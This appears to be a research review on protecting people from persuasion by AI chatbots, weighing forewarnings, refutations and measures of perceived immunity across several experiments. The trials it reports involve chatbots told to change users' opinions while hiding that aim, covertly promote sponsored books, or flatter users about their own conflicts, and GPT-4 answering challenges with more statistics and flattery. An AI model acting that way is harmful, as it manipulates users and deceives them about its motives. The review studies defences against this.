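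Games add practice and feedback. In the game that Ma and colleagues built, players competed in a ranking and earned a badge for correctly judging 80% of the items of one type. Feedback could make players' confidence more accurate by showing them their mistakes, but badges could make them feel more skilled than they are. The researchers excluded players who got fewer than half of the items right. They could not apply that rule to the control group, which did not play, so the comparison may favour the game. Other inoculation games have also changed how confident players feel in their judgements. But sorting news items does not give people practice at a conversation in which the other side adapts to their answers.

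A chatbot can provide that practice. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MindFort, a system in which a chatbot debates people to help them rehearse answers to health misinformation. In an experiment with 65 participants, the researchers compared it with a reading lesson, a writing lesson and no lesson. Participants rated their certainty about a true claim on a 15-point scale before the lesson, after it and again after reading a persuasive article that attacked the claim. Fransen and colleagues recommend this sequence of three measurements.

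After adjusting for people's initial susceptibility, the researchers found that the chatbot lesson produced more resistance than reading or writing. Szabó and colleagues call this advantage "nuanced". The comparison with reading also mixes format with content, because the reading lesson gave supportive information about the subject, while the writing lesson had people research and refute misinformation. Part of the chatbot's advantage over reading may therefore come from the refutations and not from the conversation. The attack was a fixed article, which is easier to prepare for than an AI system that can respond to objections.

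MindFort includes one measure related to confidence: after the attack, participants completed a motivation questionnaire that also asked how competent they felt. Their answers could show whether some lessons leave people feeling more capable than others, but they come too late to serve as predictions of how far the attack will move them. Researchers could instead ask participants just before the attack how many points they expect it to move them, then compare their answers with the actual shift.

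Using a friendly chatbot as the trainer could also make people overconfident. Those who win a practice debate against it may expect to do as well against a persuader that isn't helping them. One remedy would be to end the lesson with a harder opponent and tell people how they did. Lessons such as LLMimic, a game-like introduction to how language models learn, avoid this problem because they don't include a debate, but they also give people no counterarguments to use.

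### Combining the ingredients

For a chatbot that may discuss any subject, the evidence favours an inoculation that combines refutations with supporting reasons and is given some time before the conversation. The refutations could cover tactics that apply to many subjects, such as listing only facts that favour one side. Fransen and colleagues doubt that this is equivalent to the original method, because people can recognise that a message is misleading and still come to believe it. A lesson on tactics would therefore need to be tested separately against a persuasive attack.

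Supporting reasons are harder to provide on political subjects. A company or public body that supplied arguments for one housing policy would be persuading people itself, and it could not supply arguments for every view its users hold. It could include supporting reasons without taking sides by asking users to write down their own, along with the strongest objection they know of, before the conversation starts. Writing these down might also show people the limits of their knowledge, although those who write fluently could come away overconfident.

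The table lists the expected effects of each ingredient. The entries on confidence are mostly predictions, because very few of these experiments measured how persuadable people felt.

| Ingredient | Expected effect on resistance | Expected effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning alone | Moderate. Two notices about persuasive chatbots each removed about half the effect. | Lower at first. It may recover without any gain in skill. |
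| Supporting arguments alone | Little or none for truisms, possibly more on disputed subjects. | Higher. People feel surer of the belief itself. |
| Refutations alone | Strong against the arguments they cover. Less certain against new ones, especially if the attack follows at once. | Lower when people see the objections, then higher when they see the answers. |
| Refutations with supporting arguments | Moderate against both familiar and new arguments. | Higher, with better grounds than supporting arguments alone provide. |
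| Telling people they are vulnerable | Little. Sagarin and colleagues found no significant effect. | Little change, because people can assume that the statement applies to others. |
| Showing people they have been fooled | Probably positive, but the evidence comes from ratings of persuasiveness. | Intended to be lower. In Rosenthal's experiment, people felt less affected than others by a wider margin. |
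| Practice through writing, games or chatbots | Similar for reading and writing. A chatbot trainer may add something. | Probably higher, most of all when the practice is easy or rewards success. |

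## Measuring how resistant people think they are

Researchers have no standard question for perceived immunity. They may ask people to compare themselves with others, predict their own performance, say how sure they are of one answer, or rate their own skills. The same people can look overconfident on one of these questions and accurate on another.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 American adults to watch 18 short videos and say which ones AI had made. Beforehand, participants expected to get 62% right on average, which matched their actual average. They also estimated their rank among 100 American adults, at 63 on average. The researchers compared this with participants' ranks within the study, which must average 50, and concluded that people overrated their standing by about 13 places. The true overestimate may be smaller, since people who take paid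 studies online could be better at spotting AI videos than most Americans.

Individual estimates can also be far off even when the average is accurate. The least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

The table adapts the main types of question to someone about to discuss housing policy with a chatbot.

| Measure | Example question |
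|---|---|
| Self against others | How easily could a chatbot change your opinion? How easily could it change the average person's? |
| Predicted shift | How many points do you expect to move on the scale you have just used? |
| Confidence in a single judgement | You said this message was one-sided. How sure are you? |
| Self-rated literacy | How well do you understand the ways chatbots can mislead people? |
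| Defensive confidence | How well can you defend your views on housing when someone attacks them? |

### Comparing oneself with the average person

People tend to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. They also tend to think they are better than others at spotting misinformation. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, asked 151 Americans to rate themselves and the average person on separate seven-point scales. Participants rated their own ability to detect misinformation at 5.49 on average and the typical person's at 3.95, a difference of 1.51 standard deviations. They also thought they came across less misinformation than others.

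Johnson and Madsen call reluctance to take an inoculation "inoculation hesitancy", by analogy with vaccine hesitancy. Their participants thought that short training videos would help others more than themselves (5.5 against 5.1), and rated their own likelihood of watching them at only 4.52. The people who most need a warning may skip it because they already feel immune. This problem does not show up in experiments that pay everyone to sit through the treatment.

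These ratings show that people overrate themselves as a group, but identifying which individuals do so requires a test, because some people really are better than average. In two surveys reported in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021), 8,285 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 headlines and estimated their own percentile. About 90% said they were above average, and people overrated themselves by an average of 22 percentiles. Their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other.

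Measuring how resistant people think they are compared with others can mislead researchers who are judging a treatment. A lesson about manipulation might convince people that everyone else is gullible without changing how they see themselves, and the gap between the two ratings would still grow. Asking about self and others separately at least shows which rating changed.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

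A predicted shift is in the same units as the actual shift, so researchers can use it to calculate the confidence gap *G*. It also measures how persuadable people think they are, whereas Johnson and Madsen, Lyons and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues asked about spotting false or artificial content.

People can be poor at predicting their own behaviour around AI. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it for 47%. On the easiest tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

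*The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information* (Albarracín and Mitchell, 2004) describes a finding by Wilson and colleagues (1998) that people feared subliminal messages but were willing to face open ones, which they expected to resist. Open messages are in fact more effective than subliminal ones. This raises a concern about forewarnings, which turn hidden persuasion into open persuasion. People might feel safe with a chatbot because they now know what it is trying to do.

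Some people will predict zero change in their opinion because they are embarrassed to admit that a machine could sway them. Others may stick to their original opinion during the conversation to make their prediction come true, so being asked would itself make them more resistant. Researchers could check for this added resistance by asking only a random half of participants for a prediction.

Asking people after the conversation how persuasive the chatbot was avoids that problem, but their rating mixes what they expected with what they noticed, so it can't replace a prediction. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, people who had received the strong warning about bias rated the chatbot as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31). They may have been right, since the warning did reduce its influence.

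### Confidence in single judgements

Researchers can also ask how sure people are of each answer they give. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls these ratings well calibrated if people who report 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

This kind of confidence can indicate accuracy. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether 20 headlines, half of them false, were true and to rate their confidence in each judgement. More confident judgements were more often correct, both in this sample and in a second sample of 498 people.

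The researchers also measured general confidence, using a task in which people guess what six very blurred images show and then estimate how many they got right. The images are so hard to recognise that the estimates were almost unrelated to actual performance (a correlation of −0.02). People with high general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones in the first sample, but not detectably worse in the second. A treatment that makes people more confident overall may therefore be less useful than one that helps them notice when a particular answer is doubtful.

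Confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy when the material is ambiguous. In *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* (2024), people's confidence did not reliably predict whether they had judged a news item correctly. A chatbot's list of true but selective statistics may be more like ambiguous news than like a plainly false headline. People can also be persuaded by a message even when they confidently and correctly judge it to be one-sided.

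### Rating one's own AI literacy

Self-rated literacy is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least useful as a sign of skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which 2,765 people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.156. In one of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus and colleagues, 2025), self-ratings correlated at 0.04 with a new test. That test correlated at 0.58 with another objective test, so a bad test is unlikely to explain the low correlation with self-ratings.

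All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other. But a separate study, *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Among 288 teachers, correlations between self-rated and tested aspects of AI literacy ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

Narrower questions may predict actual performance better. When Xue and colleagues asked people to rate their ability to detect AI-generated content, those who rated themselves highly were better at detecting AI videos. They were also more overconfident about their score, their rank and their judgment of each video.

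Part of the apparent link between AI literacy and overconfidence in that last result could come from measuring overconfidence as a self-estimate minus a score. People who rate their literacy generously will probably predict their scores generously too, which raises both measures. The subtraction also makes anyone who scores badly through bad luck look overconfident. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of Canadian adults' skills, avoids difference scores for this reason. Randomised trials suffer less from both problems because their groups are alike on average.

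### Whether training inflates confidence

The best-known evidence that inoculation raises confidence comes from *Bad News*, a game in which players run a fake-news operation and learn six manipulation tactics. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people rate 18 invented tweets, play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes, and rate the tweets again. On seven-point scales, *Bad News* lowered the tweets' perceived reliability by 0.36 points more than *Tetris* did (*d* = −0.60) and raised people's confidence in their ratings by 0.27 points more (*d* = 0.52).

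Basol and colleagues reported that *Bad News* raised confidence only among the 71% of people whose ratings had moved in the right direction, but their results don't establish this. Relative to *Tetris*, the game raised confidence by 0.31 points among people who improved and by 0.14 among the rest. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it came from only about 70 people, compared with about 128 in the first group. The researchers didn't report a test of the difference between the two figures. A rough calculation from their results puts it at 0.17 points, with an interval from about −0.13 to 0.47, so confidence may have risen just as much in people who did not improve.

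The definition of "right direction" is also a problem because all 18 tweets were fake, so a player who came to distrust everything counted as having improved. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four repetitions of the experiment that included more true tweets. The game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. If Basol and colleagues' players also became more suspicious of tweets in general, their extra confidence was at least partly misplaced.

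Other training has had different effects, as the mixed results for Biddlestone and colleagues' videos suggest. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes an AI-literacy workshop that improved how students used a chatbot in a science task but barely changed their ratings of their own knowledge and skills. Anyone relying on those ratings would have concluded that the workshop achieved very little. The ratings also did not predict how students behaved.

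A separate risk is that people who rehearse counterarguments with an AI trainer may credit themselves with some of its work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites related research by Fernandes and colleagues, in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4.

Training can raise confidence, but it doesn't always. None of these results shows false confidence about resisting persuasion, because the participants judged content or completed tasks and did not face anyone trying to change their minds.

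### Whether overconfident people are more susceptible

Lyons and colleagues had browsing records for some of their respondents. In the first survey, 6.5% of people visited a false-news site, and those near the top of the overconfidence scale were about 6 percentage points more likely to visit one than those near the bottom. Overconfident people also said they were more willing to like or share false stories, especially stories that suited their politics. In the second survey, which had browsing records for only 767 people, there was no clear link between overconfidence and visits.

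These are correlations, and low ability could explain much of them. Lyons and colleagues calculated overconfidence as perceived ability minus actual ability, so people who were bad at judging news automatically scored higher. When they entered the two as separate predictors, actual ability predicted visits to false-news sites, but perceived ability did not clearly do so. They point out that they measured perceived ability with two questions and actual ability with 12 headlines, so perceived ability would tend to look less important even if it mattered equally, because its measure was noisier. The influence could also run the other way, if regular readers of false news come to think they are good at spotting it.

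The blurred-image task avoids the subtraction problem. In a conference poster, *Does overconfidence undermine misinformation interventions?*, Binnendyk, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether overconfident people benefit less from inoculation. They inoculated 492 people and compared them with 508 controls on ten items, some manipulative and some neutral. Inoculation improved discernment. The benefit was 0.75 at the zero point of the overconfidence scale and fell by 0.23 with each extra unit of overconfidence (*p* = .042). In a separate study of about 1,000 people, fact-checks also worked slightly less well on overconfident participants.

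Binnendyk and colleagues call the effect modest, and a *p*-value just under the usual .05 threshold is weak support for an interaction of this kind. The researchers could not randomly assign overconfidence, so a related trait might be responsible. The result also concerns only the confidence people have before a lesson. It gives some reason to expect a warning to help least among those who think they don't need it, but it doesn't show whether the warning adds to their overconfidence.

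### From confidence to exposure

Albarracín and Mitchell studied how people behave when they have defensive confidence, meaning trust in their ability to defend their views. They measured it with 12 statements, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody". Scores were stable over two weeks (a correlation of 0.83 among 48 students), which suggests a lasting trait that a brief notice might not shift much. They also wrote versions about single issues such as gun control. A new version about arguing with chatbots might respond more to treatment.

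Some researchers proposed that people who doubt their defences stay safe by avoiding opposing arguments, while confident people engage with them and are sometimes persuaded. In one of their experiments, 75 students wrote about a time when they had felt sure that nothing could change their mind, or a time when they had felt that anything could. They then said which texts about abortion they would like to read. Prior opinion strongly predicted a preference for agreeing texts among those who had recalled feeling doubtful (a correlation of 0.69), but less so among those who had recalled feeling sure (0.36). Because the researchers assigned the writing task at random, this is causal evidence that confidence makes people more open to the other side, though the experiment measured only what they wanted to read.

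A later study of 193 students also examined changes of opinion, but it measured defensive confidence without manipulating it. Students chose and read one of two strongly argued texts, one for abortion and one against. Opinions before and after reading correlated at 0.70 among the less confident students and 0.37 among the more confident, which suggests that confident students changed more. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for which text each student had chosen. The evidence for this last step, opinion change, is weaker than for the first. The researchers used different scales before and after, and a low correlation shows that students' opinions shifted relative to one another but not how far anyone's opinion moved.

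Other research gives some support to the exposure step. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, pooled studies of what people choose to read and found a moderate preference for information that agrees with their views. People with little confidence in their beliefs were less willing to look at opposing views, according to a summary by the University of Illinois News Bureau. In a German experiment on mental-health blogs, *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias* (2019), participants with low confidence also tended to choose posts that matched their existing attitudes.

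Reading opposing arguments is usually a good habit, and changing one's mind after a strong one isn't a failure. Defensive confidence becomes a risk when the opposing arguments come from a system that selects or invents its evidence. We can't tell from Albarracín and Mitchell's data whether inoculation would offset the effect of the extra exposure, because their students weren't inoculated and each read only one text.

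### Why people need some confidence

The best argument against simply lowering people's confidence comes from Albarracín and Mitchell's data. After accounting for which text students had read, they found that the less confident ones ended up 1.66 points closer to the opposing message. Confidence seemed to make people more likely to encounter a strong argument but better at resisting it. If someone is going to talk to a persuasive chatbot anyway, because their bank or employer uses it to answer questions, only their ability to resist matters. A warning that convinces them they are helpless could leave them worse off.

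Low confidence does not necessarily make people more careful, either. In the German experiment, people with low confidence ended up with more polarised attitudes when the posts had credible sources. Banerjee and colleagues warn that treatments meant to reduce overconfidence could also weaken people's trust in their accurate judgements. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback on performance lowered confidence without improving accuracy.

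Winning or losing an argument may then affect how confident people are. Tormala and Petty (2002), whose work Albarracín and Mitchell review, found that people became more certain of an opinion after resisting a message they believed to be strong. An inoculation that tells people they have beaten a strong argument, when they have beaten only a weakened one, could make them more certain in the same way.

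Trying to resist persuasion and failing may be worse than not trying. Rucker and Petty (2002) showed people a strong advertisement for a medicine and asked some of them to list only negative thoughts about it. The advertisement persuaded both groups, but those who had tried to find fault with it were more confident in their new, favourable opinion. Someone who argues hard with a chatbot and loses might likewise hold the new opinion more firmly than someone who didn't resist. Studies could test this by measuring both people's opinions after the conversation and how sure they are of them.

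## Testing resistance to chatbots that argue a case

Several research teams have tested directly whether warnings protect people, by giving them a notice or a lesson and then having them talk to a chatbot instructed to change their opinions or choices. If Velez and colleagues are right that an AI company would need open persuasion like this to have a meaningful effect, it deserves the most attention. Most of the treatments seemed to help. However, none of them refuted the arguments people were about to hear, so these trials are better evidence about forewarnings than about full inoculations.

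### Orchinik and Rand's two studies

The 3,208 Americans in Orchinik and Rand's experiments first rated their views on a political topic. Some of them, chosen at random, then read the notice. Everyone had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to shift their view, and then rated their view again. The notice said that AI systems make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It didn't say that this chatbot would try to persuade anyone.

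In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of five answers, four of which were ratings from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether the participant supported denser housing nearby. For the fifth, participants chose whether a $100 donation should go to Right to the City, which works against gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which promotes zoning reform. The notice reduced movement towards the chatbot's side by 1.81 points, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.89. The donation choice made up only a fifth of this score, so the result doesn't show whether the notice changed that choice as well as people's stated opinions.

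In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The notice reduced the shift by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero (−0.04 to 6.51). In another group, the notice also said which side the chatbot would argue for, and the reduction was 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93). Naming the side had no detectable additional effect, but the intervals are wide enough that it could still make a difference of a point or two.

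Trust in generative AI, scored out of 100, fell 0.83 points more among warned people than among the others, and the interval for this difference included zero (−2.35 to 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the notice did not simply put people off AI. That is reasonable, but people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount an honest chatbot. Neither study included an honest chatbot.

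### How a quarter becomes a half

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The same data give a reduction of 2.06 points, which is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points the control groups moved on average.

Weighting explains part of the discrepancy. A pooled analysis gives more weight to precise results, and the housing study's effect, measured in points, was smaller and far more precisely estimated. The control groups' shifts varied greatly between topics and studies, and the method weights results more evenly when they differ this widely. The second study therefore counts for more in the average control-group shift (8.42) than in the average effect (2.06), so dividing one figure by the other combines averages that weight the studies differently.

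The percentage is also sensitive to chance. Orchinik and Rand divided the warning's effect by the control group's shift in each of 32 comparisons, then pooled the resulting percentages. Thirty of the comparisons came from the second study, which had only about 27 people per group on each topic, so luck had a large influence on how far a control group moved.

Suppose, as an invented example, that unwarned people really move 10 points on some topic and warned people move 7, a reduction of 30%. If the control group moves 15 points by chance, the reduction looks like 53%. If it moves only 5, the warning appears to increase persuasion by 40%. These errors don't cancel out when the results are pooled, because dividing by a larger control-group movement also makes a result look more precise. If each group's average has a standard error of 5 points, which is about right for groups of this size, the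 53% reduction gets roughly 22 times the weight of the 40% increase. The pooled estimate is then a 49% reduction instead of the true 30%.

Something like this may explain why the result looks much more certain as a percentage. In the same data, the pooled effect is 3 standard errors from zero when measured in points and more than 8 when expressed as a percentage.

Another bias, in the opposite direction, understates the share of persuasion that the warning removed. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, except that its side was random for people who started between 40 and 60. Ratings that drift back towards the middle through regression to the mean therefore count as movement towards the chatbot's side. If drift accounted for 2 of the 8.42 points, the warning removed 2.06 of the remaining 6.42, or about a third. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair,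 since both groups drift.

Overall, I would put the reduction somewhere between a quarter and a half.

The measurements also came minutes after the notice, and the notice may have hinted at what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just read that AI can manipulate people may be reluctant to admit that they changed their mind.

### Why a stated motive may work where a label fails

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, offers firmer evidence that a warning can halve persuasion. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no notice, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, or the label plus a statement of the chatbot's motive. The statement began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the policy the chatbot would promote. It also quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the one to hide its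 aim.

The label left the shift in opinion almost unchanged (13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice), while the stated motive halved it. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than about 2 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, so inattention doesn't explain its failure. A likelier reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI system. Among participants who saw no label, 98% realised this, and three in ten falsely remembered seeing a label.

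That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also failed when they did tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing at all. Among those told nothing, only 31% thought an AI had written the message.

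The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Although almost all the people who saw the AI label believed it, they moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

Labels can work on other kinds of content. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This makes sense because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, unlike an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it.

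Orchinik and Rand, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, explain their results with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives how persuaders operate. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use that knowledge to question the motive, look for tactics and argue back. Information about a source should therefore help people resist persuasion when it reveals an intention they had not recognised, and do little when it reveals only who is speaking.

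People may be especially slow to suspect a motive in AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing views when told that the message came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. An AI label could therefore reassure people, while telling them the chatbot's motive would remove the reason for that reassurance. The model may also partly explain why warnings have done less against flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with its user offers no opposing case to argue with.

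Participants' behaviour in the British trial fits this account. Those who had read the motive reported more counterarguing, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They were no angrier than people who saw only the label. But they answered the questions about counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so some may have inferred from their unchanged opinion that they had argued back. Because the card combined the motive, the method and the instruction to conceal, the trial also can't show which of these mattered.

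### Warning people about political bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison gave people a different reason to be suspicious. Each of 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to remain truthful.

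Beforehand, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group read this along with facts linking OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians. A third group read only that AI systems may show some bias despite efforts to prevent it, and a control group read nothing.

Agreement with the mistaken claim, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore reduced the drop by 23% and the longer one by 28%. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the claim entirely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. The general notice about bias made no detectable difference.

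Orchinik and Rand's notice was also general, but it reduced persuasion, possibly because of its wording. It raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. That explanation would fit the persuasion knowledge model, but the experiments also differed in their topics and outcomes. A proper test would vary only the wording.

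The longer partisan warning led people to write and argue more, with little sign that they lost interest or dismissed the chatbot out of hand. Their resistance did not clearly benefit them, because ChatGPT was presenting the consensus of economists and they kept more of their misconceptions. Their trust in AI as a source of reliable information also fell slightly (*d* = −0.10).

### When a stated motive did little

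Warnings about motive have not always worked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive. A randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue counted as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it promoted them, 61.2% did. When it promoted them but people saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did.

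The fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The warning and labels removed about 17% of the effect of active promotion, measured against the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first.

Many people seem not to have connected the warning with their own choice. Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Warned people scored 35.1% for accuracy, which is low given that they had seen the labels throughout, and unwarned people scored 17.9%. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone reconsider swapping their book for $1. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in both groups.

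Shoppers choosing between unfamiliar books have no prior opinion to defend. Someone who knows that a shop assistant earns commission may still like the recommended book, and it may be a good choice. Evidence that a warning helps people defend their political opinions is therefore a poor reason to expect it to help them resist a sales pitch.

### A lesson instead of a warning

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play LLMimic, the game about how language models learn, which takes about 15 minutes. Players acted as a model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and picking the responses that a scoring system would reward. The game also showed them examples of manipulation and had them write persuasive messages. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

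Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one asked for money without naming a cause, and one helped people book a hotel while favouring certain hotels. Among those who had watched the video, 59.4% paid or chose a favoured hotel, compared with 48.2% of those who had played LLMimic.

After adjusting for people's backgrounds and the type of chatbot, Fan and colleagues found that the lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58, *p* = .045). The share of people persuaded fell by less, about a fifth, because odds are the number persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. Without the adjustments, a rough calculation gives an odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.03 that includes 1, or no effect. The lesson's effect was not significant for any of the three chatbots taken separately.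 Participants also knew that the money was imaginary.

A charity appeal is also a debatable example of an attack. The share of people donating to Save the Children fell from 75.9% to 69.2%, which Fan and colleagues count as a success for the lesson. They see signs of discernment because, among people who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the chatbot with no cause. But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, and those who chose to pay are no longer a random sample.

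Self-rated AI literacy rose from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. These ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion, which is another reason not to use them as evidence that a lesson works.

### When the chatbot answers back

If warnings work by making people argue, their value may depend on how the chatbot responds. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and many questioned the model's suggestions.

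When consultants challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and offered reassurance, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. This is worrying because much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. People who feel safe because they are willing to challenge a chatbot may prompt it to produce more of the claims that persuade them.

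The study had no group that refrained from challenging the model, so it can't show whether challenging made anyone easier to persuade. Stephen Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to stand by its recommendation.

The British trial gives some reassurance. People who knew the chatbot's motive sent slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), yet their opinions shifted only half as far. But those conversations lasted at most six rounds, and a determined user could go on for much longer. A warning could reduce this risk by telling people to check claims outside the chat, a recommendation from the consultant study.

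### How resistant the participants felt

None of these trials reports how much people expected the chatbot to change their views. The table shows the closest question asked in each trial that tested a warning or lesson.

| Trial | Closest question | When people answered | Difference after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Trust in generative AI | Before and after the conversation | 0.83 points lower out of 100, not significant |
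| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Awareness of the chatbot's persuasion and tactics | After the conversation | 0.71 points higher out of 7 than with the label alone |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | How persuasive the chatbot was | After the conversation | Lower (*d* = −0.31) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Whether the chatbot had promoted certain books, and which | After choosing a book | 17 percentage points more accurate |
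| Fan and colleagues | Ability to prevent AI from influencing everyday decisions | After the lesson, before the conversation | 0.13 points higher out of 7, not significant |

Only Fan and colleagues asked about something close to perceived immunity at the right time. LLMimic players rated their ability to prevent AI from influencing them at 5.50, compared with 5.37 in the control group. A rough interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.40, so the lesson may have had no effect on perceived immunity or raised it modestly. The question was about everyday decisions in general, and people might have answered differently about a chatbot asking them for money.

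Asking people after a conversation how persuasive a chatbot was is a poor substitute for measuring what they choose. LLMimic players rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than the control group did (5.23 against 4.44), yet fewer of them chose the hotels it promoted.

Even without a direct measure, the size of the protection limits how much false confidence a warning can create. Suppose unwarned people expect to move by 3 points, as in the earlier worked example. A warning that convinces them they won't move at all lowers their predicted shift by 3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's motive card lowered the actual shift by more than 6 points, so on average even that much added confidence would be justified. Warned people who expected no influence would still be wrong, because opinions moved by 6.3 points with the card, but less wrong than unwarned people.

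Orchinik and Rand's notice lowered the actual shift by only about 2 points, so the same gain in confidence would exceed that protection by about a point. The size of the risk therefore depends on how much people who haven't been warned expect a chatbot to influence them.

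## Testing resistance to flattery and biased writing suggestions

Warnings have been less effective against AI systems that influence people without openly arguing with them, such as flattering chatbots and writing assistants that offer biased suggestions. In the main trials of both kinds of system, warned people ended up with views close to those of unwarned people.

### Three banners about flattery

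In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. To qualify, they needed an experience that matched one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any step, such as apologising, unless the person asked about it. Each conversation ended after eight exchanges.

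The study randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in the banner that stayed above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another read only that the chatbot was AI, the kind of disclosure that recent legislative proposals focus on. A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about how this harms relationships and well-being.

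The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Similarly, in research on flattery covered by the technology news site The Decoder, people who knew that a reply came from AI trusted it less but were just as susceptible to its flattery.

The two banners warning about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations each. But people who saw the warnings felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner.

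After the conversation, participants rated how much they had been in the right, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. None of the banners significantly changed either rating.

### How much protection the trial leaves possible

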